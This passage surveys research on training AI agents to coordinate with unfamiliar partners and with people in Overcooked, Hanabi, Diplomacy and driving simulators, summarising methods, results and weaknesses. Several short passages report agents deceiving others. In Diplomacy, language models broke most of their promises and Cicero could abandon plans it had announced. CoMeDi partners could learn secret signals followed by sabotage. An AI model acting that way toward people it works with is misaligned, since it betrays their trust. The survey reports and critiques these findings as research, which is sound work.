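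Kang and colleagues tested state blocking in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and the agents must settle on one. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 in cross-play, while agents trained with state blocking scored 957 in cross-play. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit, the cross-play score was 32 with self-play and 168 with state blocking. It fell to 38 without the restricted partners and to 69 without the copies.

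Kang and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people, who did not know which method had produced their partner. State-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions with people per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth coordination. The comparison may favor state-blocking, because the researchers tuned it for each environment but followed the official implementations of its rivals. All players in these games can see everything, so the results don't show whether the method would help in games where players give hints about hidden cards.

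### From agreement between programs to agreement with people

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether cross-play between runs of the same code overstates how well agents written by independent programmers would coordinate. They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai with different technical details and kept the 11 that played competently. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions. For Other-Play in this game, cross-play between runs is therefore a fair substitute for cross-play between implementations, but this result does not show how well the agents would coordinate with people.

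*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced AH2AC2, a benchmark that tests agents with more human-like partners. The researchers trained human proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live. Behaviour cloning alone produced fragile players that often lost all their lives, so the researchers improved them with reinforcement learning while penalising departures from the cloned policy. The resulting two-player proxies predicted a person's exact move 63 percent of the time and gave hints about as often as people did. Each entrant plays 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train with them.

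| Two-player entrant | Average score with the human proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a model cloned from 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other, so the Off-Belief agent scored within two points of that without any human game data. Other-Play's median was 19, far above its average, which suggests that it usually coordinated well but sometimes failed completely. The researchers gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a description of the website's conventions, and it averaged 9.91 over 100 games.

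These results agree with the good ratings that people gave Off-Belief agents, but they come from models of one community. The website's players all draw on the same published collection of conventions, and other groups may play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues have also not yet tested the proxies in live games with people.

Off-Belief Learning probably does well in Hanabi because hints have a literal meaning that everybody shares, and many human conventions build on that meaning. Keeping left or right has no such basis, so agents that agree with one another may still collide with people. To avoid collisions, an agent needs either information about which side people take or enough practice with different partners to respond to either choice.

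## Training one agent against many simulated partners (2021 onward)

An agent can learn to respond both to people who keep left and to people who keep right by practising with simulated partners of both kinds. Strouse and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2021, and much later research has tried to make the simulated partners more useful. All the cooperators in this research learned from a shared reward in games without opponents, so the results provide little evidence about agents trained to compete.

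### The two stages

The trainer first builds a population of K partners with fixed policies, π₁ to π_K, then trains one cooperator as the best response to all of them:

cooperator = the policy π that maximises (1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + … + J(π, π_K)]

As before, J is the expected return of a pair.

Suppose a cooperator and its partner must walk past each other ten times in an episode, and half the partners always keep left while the other half always keep right. A cooperator with no memory passes successfully five times on average, whatever it does. One with a memory can guess at the first meeting and then keep to the same side as its partner, which gives an average of 9.5. If every partner kept left, the cooperator would learn to always keep left without observing its partner, scoring 10 in training and 0 with a person who keeps right.

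The population therefore needs to include partners that use conventions like people's, and the cooperator must be able to tell its partners apart. Most research has focused on the population.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play, a method from Strouse and colleagues, trains 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds so that they can settle on different conventions. The population includes three versions of each agent: the untrained one, which acts more or less at random; one saved when the agent earned half its final score; and the finished one. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners and need no extra training. The idea of using earlier versions comes from competitive self-play, where they serve as opponents.

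Training with older versions of the agents, as well as the finished ones, more than doubled the number of dishes the cooperator's team delivered with a human proxy as partner, from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. The number of agents mattered less. A population of four agents and their older versions led to 8.4 deliveries, and going beyond 32 agents brought almost no gain.

The researchers had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with agents from the different training methods, in random order, for ten cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a cloned human model (p < 0.001 for each). The agent did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. Training without the older versions significantly lowered the score with people, as it had with the proxy.

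After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over the self-play agent (p < 0.001) and the population-play agent (p = 0.011), but its advantage over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The Fictitious Co-Play agent probably succeeded partly because it had practised with clumsy partners. People stood still much of the time, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do. In four of the five kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more of the game moving than any other agent, which suggests that people blocked it less. It also used two pots slightly more evenly than people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked partners that would "let me hand them tomatoes/plates".

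The human-model agent had trained with a single model, cloned from half of the five games recorded in each kitchen, while the other agent had trained with 96 partners. The result therefore does not show that human data has little value.

### Rewarding unusual actions

Different random seeds do not guarantee different behaviour. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore gave partners a bonus for acting differently from the rest of the population. Each partner still trains with a copy of itself, but its reward for an action becomes:

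task reward − α × log(average probability that the population gives this action)

If four of five partners always turn left in some situation and the fifth always turns right, the average probability is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, turning left earns a bonus of 0.22 and turning right earns 1.61. α sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward.

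The bonus increases the entropy of the population's average policy, hence the name Maximum Entropy Population training. But that entropy can be high either because the partners differ from one another or because each behaves randomly. Five identical partners that choose every action at random would receive the largest possible bonus, and only the task reward discourages this. Zhao and colleagues saw more randomness in their trained partners, including one that put an onion down in an arbitrary spot.

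The method also changes the second stage. A cooperator that maximises its average score can neglect difficult partners, because easy ones offer higher returns. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank partners by how badly the cooperator does with them and select the most difficult ones more often for training. This moves training towards maximising the cooperator's lowest score with any partner. They prove that the cooperator will score at least close to this minimum with a person who plays almost exactly like a partner in the population, but they don't prove that the population contains such a partner.

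### Partners that cannot work together

Unusual actions may not matter to a teammate. Two cooks can divide the work in the same way but walk by different routes, and a person used to one could work with the other at once. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure difference by what happens when partners from separate training runs play together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners to the population one at a time. A new partner π should do well with its own copy and badly with every earlier partner:

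value of adding π = J(π, π) − (π's best score with any earlier partner)

If π scores 100 with a copy of itself and its best score with any earlier partner is 90, it adds only 10, because the population already includes a very similar partner. If its best score with earlier partners is 20, it adds 80.

A partner can also earn a high value through sabotage. It might begin each game by leaving a plate in a strange place. If the other cook picks up the plate, the partner treats that cook as a copy of itself and cooperates. Otherwise, it ruins the game. Its value is then close to 100, although its cooking may be ordinary. In Sarkar and colleagues' derivation, the value is multiplied by the probability that somebody really plays like π, but the training objective leaves this probability out. Sabotage scores well because of that omission, since few people who want to make soup would play this way.

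CoMeDi's remedy is mixed-play. In some training games, the opening moves come from a random mixture of play with a copy of the new partner and play with an earlier partner. At a random moment, without any signal, the game switches to play with the copy alone, and the new partner receives the ordinary reward from then on. A teammate ignoring the plate is therefore no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded. A related Hanabi method prevents sabotage by reinterpreting what the hidden cards might be, much as Off-Belief Learning does, but that method cannot work in Overcooked, where nothing is hidden.

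Sarkar and colleagues also train their cooperator differently, by having it play with a copy of itself while learning to imitate the moves of every partner in the population. In a study with people in Overcooked, it scored significantly higher than a self-play agent and an agent trained with partners that merely acted differently from one another. Participants also rated it higher than both, and its teams scored above human level.

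### Partners with aims of their own

People may behave differently because they want different things. A cook might dislike walking, or enjoy plating soup more than delivering it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* represents such preferences as hidden rewards. Its method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains two agents together in a mixed-motive game, where one maximises the ordinary task reward and the other maximises a hidden reward. Each new hidden reward produces a different partner, and the agent meant to work with humans then trains with a collection of these partners.

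The paper proves that a suitable hidden reward exists for any human policy that is consistent and does not adapt to the other player. That reward could simply give points for each action the person was going to take, so its existence is no evidence that the rewards a researcher tries will resemble real preferences. People also adapt to their partners, but the proof does not cover policies that adapt. Sarkar and colleagues object that someone has to specify the range of possible rewards, which may be impractical in complex environments.

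### Generating partners from recorded games

Any population contains a limited number of partners, and people may play in ways that fall between them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that trains a model to produce new partners. The model has two networks, trained together on many recorded games. An encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarise a player's style, and a decoder uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action.

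For each practice game, GAMMA draws 16 random numbers, and the decoder plays as a partner whose style depends on them. Numbers between those of two recorded players should produce a style between theirs. The cooperator learns by reinforcement learning, as before.

The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. When few human games are available, the researchers first train the model on simulated partners, then adjust it using the human games. They also encode the human games as playing styles, average them, and draw most practice partners from styles near that average.

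Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine kinds of agent. They used Counter Circuit and a new kitchen based on it, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. These are the average scores:

| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, used directly | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy, used directly | Multi-strategy, with GAMMA |
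|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

The version that combined a Maximum Entropy Population with human games scored highest, at 91 in Counter Circuit and 93 in Multi-strategy Counter. In their text, Liang and colleagues report gains of 60 and 43 percent over the best rival methods, but their scores show gains of about 20 and 9 percent, and the second is not statistically significant.

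GAMMA improved the average in seven of the eight comparisons, although the small gain with a Maximum Entropy Population in Counter Circuit could be due to chance. In-between styles may have prepared the cooperators for more kinds of people. The decoder's mistakes in copying its sources may also have helped, by putting the cooperators in more unusual situations. The study does not separate these explanations.

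A generative model cannot supply a strategy that is missing from the recordings it was trained on. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes in the new kitchen, and neither did the partners GAMMA generated from them.

The low scores for Fictitious Co-Play conflict with Strouse and colleagues' results, in which it beat training with a cloned human model. Liang and colleagues started from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, but the same reduction in the original tests with a proxy lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1, so population size probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. The two groups also used different learning algorithms and network designs, so a method's ranking may depend heavily on its implementation.

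### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so a cooperator may spend much of its training with styles it already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary, a second learner that searches the generative model for partners the cooperator struggles with. The adversary chooses only the numbers that describe a partner, and the decoder, which no longer learns, chooses the partner's actions. The adversary is therefore limited to styles the decoder has learned, and cannot invent a secret signal followed by sabotage, as CoMeDi's partners might.

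An adversary that simply tried to lower the team's score would choose useless partners. When the researchers tested this, it found partners that stood still in a corner. They therefore reward the adversary for the cooperator's regret:

regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, cooperator)

If an idle partner earns 0 with a copy of itself and 40 with the cooperator, which does all the work, regret is −40. If a capable partner earns 100 with its copy but 40 with the cooperator, regret is 60. The adversary therefore selects partners that can score well with a copy of themselves but not yet with the cooperator. As the cooperator learns to work with one style of partner, regret for that style falls, and the adversary switches to another.

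Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method with 40 people in the same two kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, it scored significantly higher than all five rivals and 38 percent higher than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA or from direct training with a Maximum Entropy Population. The researchers suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. This is doubtful, because in the earlier study the version of GAMMA that used human games scored 91 in that kitchen, while the version they tested scored 81. Some of their p-values are below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is implausibly small for 40 people. The tests may have treated repeated measurements from one person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

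### Partners written as programs

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to define differences between partners in words. A model writes many short descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who only takes onions to the pot, and selects those that are realistic, relevant and specific. The method then turns each description into a small program that plays the game. A model that can interpret images checks whether the program's play matches the description, and if it doesn't, another model suggests corrections. The finished programs become the partner population, and the cooperator practises more often with the ones it finds difficult.

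Teiletche and colleagues tested their cooperators by pairing them with handwritten programs in four games, including Overcooked. PopGen had the highest average score in each game, though its results overlapped with CoMeDi's in two. PopGen averaged 31 points with its most difficult partner in Overcooked, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for Maximum Entropy Population training and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. Its score with that partner varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 45.

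The Fictitious Co-Play cooperator scored zero because most partners in its training population fetched onions, so it almost never learned to fetch any itself and failed with partners that left this job to it. Training with partners in a few distinct roles was enough to prevent such failures. With one or two kinds of PopGen partner, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one test partner, but with three or more, the lowest score rose sharply.

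The researchers also asked a language model for rewards and trained partners to maximise them, an approach similar to Hidden-Utility Self-Play. These partners matched their descriptions in 43 percent of test games, compared with 66 percent for the partners written as code. A plausible reward may therefore not reliably produce a particular style of play.

The tests probably favoured PopGen because both the practice partners and the test partners were programs with clearly defined roles, although the language models had no access to the test partners. Teiletche and colleagues did not test the agents with people, who may switch roles halfway through a game or forget what they are carrying.

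### Did the old kitchens test coordination?

The evidence for nearly all these methods comes from the game Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues argue that agents fail in its original kitchen layouts largely because partners lead them into unfamiliar situations, not because their conventions clash. If so, a method can succeed in those layouts without solving the harder problem of coordinating with partners who follow different conventions.

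They illustrate the difference with a variant of the cat-and-dog game from *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice now presses one of several buttons, which lights either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players need no convention. But a Bob trained in self-play sees only the bulbs that his own Alice tends to light, so he fails when a stranger presses another button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with everyone.

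Their main evidence is the experiment in which self-play agents started games from a wider range of positions. The wider range closed most of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but only 40 percent of it in Coordination Ring, where 71 points remained. Cooks in that kitchen can circle clockwise or anticlockwise, so clashing conventions could well explain the remaining gap. The other two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

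The starting positions also came from games between the same ten agents the researchers later tested together, so each agent had practised in situations its future partners had helped create. Agents from separate laboratories could not do this. The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar situations matter a great deal in some kitchens, but it does not show that conventions hardly matter.

The argument suggests another reason for the success of Fictitious Co-Play. An untrained partner has no convention to learn, but it leaves objects in odd places and stands in the way, much as the random Alice lights every bulb. The large benefit from older versions may come partly from practice with such situations. Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, so their test cannot show how much each contributed.

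Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make coordination harder to avoid. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and the recipe varies. The researchers built three kinds of task, each in two sizes:

- In Grounded Coordination, only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can pay to press a button that shows it to the other, or use a private signal, such as putting an ingredient on a certain counter.
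- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out a signal during the game.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it through actions, for instance by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

These are the average cross-play scores. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

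| Task | Self-play | Self-play with varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Fictitious Co-Play scored highest in the first four tasks and lowest in the last two. Even its score of 46 is far below the 154 that self-play agents earned in the same task with their usual partners. Gessler and colleagues used a small population and note that a larger one might help. They did not test the other population methods. Varied starting positions helped in most tasks but left large gaps in every task, so the new tasks require more than experience of unusual situations.

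### When one policy has to suit everyone

The protocol tasks are difficult for a cooperator that cannot work out a partner's signals during the game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second stage of training can fail to teach this skill. In its example, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob guesses the number or declines to guess, and then learns the answer. They play 16 rounds, and an attentive Bob could work out Alice's code within a few. But as the researchers added more Alices to the population, a single Bob trained with all of them increasingly settled on one cautious policy for every Alice.

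Ni and colleagues instead group partners that work well with one another and train a specialist for each group. During the game, other networks estimate which group the partner resembles and select the specialist. In Overcooked, this method matched or beat a single cooperator in six of seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Both approaches improved as the population grew, though the specialists improved more. They tested only with simulated partners.

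Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train one cooperator with two levels in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. The upper level picks one of five or six skills based on the partner's behavior, and the lower level carries it out, with an extra reward for making each skill's actions distinct. When both were trained with the same 16 simulated partners, this cooperator scored higher than a single-level one with new simulated partners in all five kitchens. In a study with 24 people, it also outscored an earlier two-level method in every kitchen, by 30 to 75 percent. That study did not include the single-level cooperator, so it is still unclear whether two levels help with human partners.

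### Which variety is worth its cost

Variety in skill has the most direct support from tests with people, because scores fell when Strouse and colleagues removed only the older versions of the partners. It also takes the least extra computation of any kind of variety, since training already produces those versions. The rest of the method takes a lot of computation, as each of the 32 self-play agents and the cooperator trained for a billion steps, which took three to eight days per agent.

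The evidence for variety in actions is also promising. Zhao and colleagues reported that Maximum Entropy Population training worked well with people, and in Liang and colleagues' later study it scored higher than the other two simulated populations in both kitchens. Making partners incompatible has a serious weakness, since it needs protection against sabotage and, in Multi-strategy Counter, produced a population that left out tomato soup altogether. Searching a generative model for difficult partners helped in that kitchen but did not clearly help in Counter Circuit, and it first requires a population good enough to train the model.

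Recording people may take less effort than simulating partners. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with a model cloned from a few dozen short human games, less than an hour of play in total, scored 85 with people. Agents trained directly with any of the three simulated populations scored lower. The best results in both kitchens came from combining human games with simulated partners, which suggests that even a little human play is worth recording.

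Simulated partners from either source keep the same policy throughout, so they don't prepare a cooperator for someone who learns while playing. The people in Liang and colleagues' study improved from game to game, and about half of them were new to Overcooked.

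## Keeping self-play close to human behaviour in Diplomacy and driving (2021 onward)

Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent and the GAMMA agents encountered human behaviour only through their training partners. Recordings of people can also shape the learner directly, by penalising it during self-play when its choices differ from those a person would probably make. Researchers have used this approach in the board game Diplomacy and in simulated traffic. In both settings, each player has its own reward, and players get in each other's way but also have to cooperate. The agents therefore learned among rivals, unlike those trained for Overcooked and Hanabi.

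### A game of temporary alliances

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Many games end earlier, in a draw or at a time limit. Under a common scoring system, each player then receives a share:

player's score = (player's centres)² / (sum of all players' squared centres)

If four players survive with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, they score about 33, 33, 21 and 12 percent. The scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so seven equally good players average 14.3 percent.

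In Diplomacy, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its place or support another unit, including another player's. A unit needs support to dislodge an equally strong defender, so two players who want to attack a third must decide which of them attacks and which supports. The support counts only if it matches the other player's order exactly. Often either plan would work, so the choice is a convention, like keeping left or right on a path. In the full game, players settle this in private talks, but their agreements are not binding. In the "no-press" version, they cannot send messages and must infer each other's plans from the orders already revealed.

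Diplomacy is zero-sum overall, but with seven players, equilibrium play doesn't guarantee a minimum score as it does with two. Any two players can gain together at the others' expense, and a player without allies usually does badly even with good tactics.

### Self-play without human data

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes a short list of orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. A planning step approximates an equilibrium among the listed orders, and training moves both networks towards the result.

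The researchers first tried a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against the agent, DORA, as much as they liked. In 26 official games, DORA still won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side.

In seven-player Diplomacy, researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

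| Lone player | Other six players | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run is alone |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average when playing among SearchBots, although the same method had beaten the best people in the two-player game. Weak tactics are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, especially as DORA also failed among copies of an agent from a separate run of the same training. Six copies of one program play alike and can support each other, which puts any outsider at a disadvantage.

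An outsider with similar habits can still do very well, as the agent that started from human play did among SearchBots. That agent learned by nearly the same method as DORA, but started from networks trained on human games. Throughout its training games, the original human-trained network also supplied the lists of possible orders, so the agent considered only orders a person might plausibly give. All seven players in these tests were programs.

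### A price for unusual moves

Starting from human play does not keep an agent there. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the agent with the 36.3 percent score correctly predicted only 37.8 percent of people's orders. DORA predicted 29.1 percent. Their remedy, piKL, makes departures from human play costly. They first train a policy τ by behaviour cloning, which they call the anchor, then look for a policy π that maximises:

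expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum runs over all available actions a. D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how strongly π is penalised for departing from human behaviour. This kind of penalty is called regularisation.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ). Suppose in some position people support a neighbour 90 percent of the time and attack it 10 percent, and the agent expects a final score of 0.50 from supporting and 0.60 from attacking. Its odds of attacking are then (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.1/λ).

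| λ | Probability that the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

With a high λ the agent copies people, and with a low λ it takes the higher-value action almost every time. The size of the gain matters too. If attacking were worth 0.5 more instead of 0.1, the agent would attack 94 percent of the time even at λ = 0.1. If the two actions were worth the same, it would match the human frequencies at any λ above zero. The penalty therefore has the most influence where several choices are about equally good, which is where conventions matter, and the least where the usual human choice is a serious mistake.

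Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the agent was planning its moves, not during training. In no-press Diplomacy with λ = 0.1, their agent predicted people's orders about as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), it predicted people better than the same planner without a penalty and scored about 5 percent more, at least among opponents that imitated people.

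### Diplodocus among people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* added the penalty to self-play training. To allow for differences between people, its agent, Diplodocus, plans with a penalty weight λ drawn at random from a range for each player, so some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their own score. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to take the highest-scoring action, so human data affect its play mainly through its predictions of the other players' actions.

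The researchers tested two versions, trained with different mixtures of λ, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
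| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 |

Among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. DORA's score was close to the 14.3 percent average, so self-play alone produced a mediocre player by the standards of this group.

BRBot was trained as a best response to the cloned human policy, much like Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent in Overcooked. According to the paper, the tournament didn't clearly show whether BRBot or Diplodocus was stronger. The gap was wider in games between programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent. But five of the eight programs in that test planned in the same way as Diplodocus, which may have given Diplodocus an advantage.

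Three experts then reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent, though they disagreed about which version. One thought Diplodocus-High was "very much in it for itself", while another praised its ability to cooperate in some games. The experts criticised DORA for starting too many fights and for failing to anticipate grudges from people it had attacked. BRBot offered friendship to everybody at once, which one expert considered no better than offering it to nobody.

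With a small enough penalty for departing from human play, an agent can still discover strategies that people avoid. According to a professional player's account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into ones that were easier to defend. The player suspected that experienced people could improve their average results by copying one of its strategies, but hated the idea of risking a good position to do so.

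### Cicero: negotiating in English

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, added conversation. Their agent, Cicero, played the full game, with messages, in the following way:

1. A cloned model predicts the players' orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations with them.
2. A planner adjusts these predictions using the piKL penalty, so it takes into account both what a player has said and whether breaking their word would benefit them.
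3. Cicero picks orders that do well against the predicted ones, with a small penalty for unusual choices.
4. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games writes a message that fits Cicero's planned orders and those it wants from the recipient.
5. Filters remove many messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

The network that evaluates positions was trained by self-play with the same kind of penalty. Simulating conversations during that training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers relied on recorded human orders, which already reflected the agreements players had made in conversation.

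In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed ending a fight with England, and its moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and withdrew its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack, sent its fleet against Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast to defend. When England agreed on condition that France also move two armies, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it exposed.

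Cicero was largely honest because its messages described the orders it intended to give when it wrote them. But it replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so it could drop a plan it had already announced. It also modelled how its messages might affect only the current turn, not a relationship over the whole game.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points in each game, leaving an average of 12.4 percent for each of the other six players. It faced 82 opponents in all and ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games. Only the complete system played in the league, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the conversations.

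The players did not know that Cicero was a program until the researchers told them after the games. The result therefore shows how well people cooperated with an agent they took for a person. They might have trusted a known machine less or joined forces against it. The result also measures how well Cicero competed against people, since a high score for Cicero leaves less for everyone else, including its allies.

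General-purpose language models can now play full Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that when such models played each other, they broke between 60 and 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. No people took part, so these figures don't show how the models would treat a human ally.

### Self-play on the road

Drivers want to reach different places, but all want to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) warn in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that cars trained by self-play may settle on the wrong side of the road and may also pass each other more closely than people find comfortable.

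Researchers trained agents in a simulator on 200 nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. One policy controlled every vehicle in a scene. Each vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its destination and was removed if it crashed or left the road. A second version added a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of recorded driving. This penalty, D(τ, π), measures the departure in the opposite direction from piKL's and is largest when the agent almost rules out something people do.

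To test the agents alongside human driving, the researchers let each agent control one vehicle while the others repeated the recorded movements of human drivers. These are the results in 10,000 new scenes. The last two agents were trained among recorded drivers instead of copies of themselves.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 44% | 14% |
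| Self-play | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 76% | 15% |
| Recorded drivers | 72% | 20% |
| Recorded drivers with human penalty | 73% | 11% |

The penalty nearly halved the self-play agent's collisions. When every vehicle used the same policy, the two self-play agents collided at fairly similar rates, 9 percent without the penalty and 6 percent with it. Most of the difference therefore appeared only among vehicles that did not share the agent's policy. In videos, the agent trained with the penalty seemed to keep more distance from other cars and anticipate them better.

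Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play agents did better even among recorded drivers than agents trained with those drivers. But only the self-play agents with the human penalty did better at reaching the destination. Self-play agents had more collisions than the agents trained with recorded drivers, with or without the penalty, which is a serious exception for a car that has to share the road with people.

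The recorded vehicles could not react to the agent. A real driver might brake to avoid a crash that a recorded vehicle would drive straight into, or might respond badly to something the agent does. The test shows whether an agent fits in with what people did on one occasion, but not whether it can work out with them how to pass on a narrow road.

### Gigaflow: driving without human examples

A year later, Vinitsky also co-authored a paper reporting strong results without any human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator called Gigaflow to train one policy over 1.6 billion kilometres. The same network controlled all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated world.

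The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, although it had trained on none of them. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recorded scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Simple programs controlled the other vehicles in all three benchmarks, so the paper's description of the policy as driving "amidst human drivers" needs qualifying. On Waymax, these vehicles followed the paths of recorded drivers, but a standard formula for keeping a safe distance set their speed.

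Self-play without human data had produced habits unlike those of human players in Diplomacy, but it worked in driving, partly because the reward included many of the rules of the road. Agents earned reward for keeping to the centre of a lane and pointing the right way along it, and lost some for running red lights, ignoring stop signs or accelerating too sharply. The designers wrote these human conventions into the reward instead of leaving the agents to learn them from recordings.

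The road layout also settles much of what drivers would otherwise have to agree on, whereas Diplomacy's board doesn't show which ally should attack. The network receives points along the drivable lanes, so an agent can tell from the map where traffic belongs. The researchers randomly reflected their eight training maps, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so a fixed preference for one side would not have worked. One of the benchmarks includes places where people drive on the left, and the policy handled both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

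Finally, the copies behaved differently because each had its own randomly chosen weights for the parts of the reward. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Agents could not see each other's weights or destinations, so they could not count on others driving as they did. Training therefore had some of the benefits of a varied partner population, even though a single network controlled every agent.

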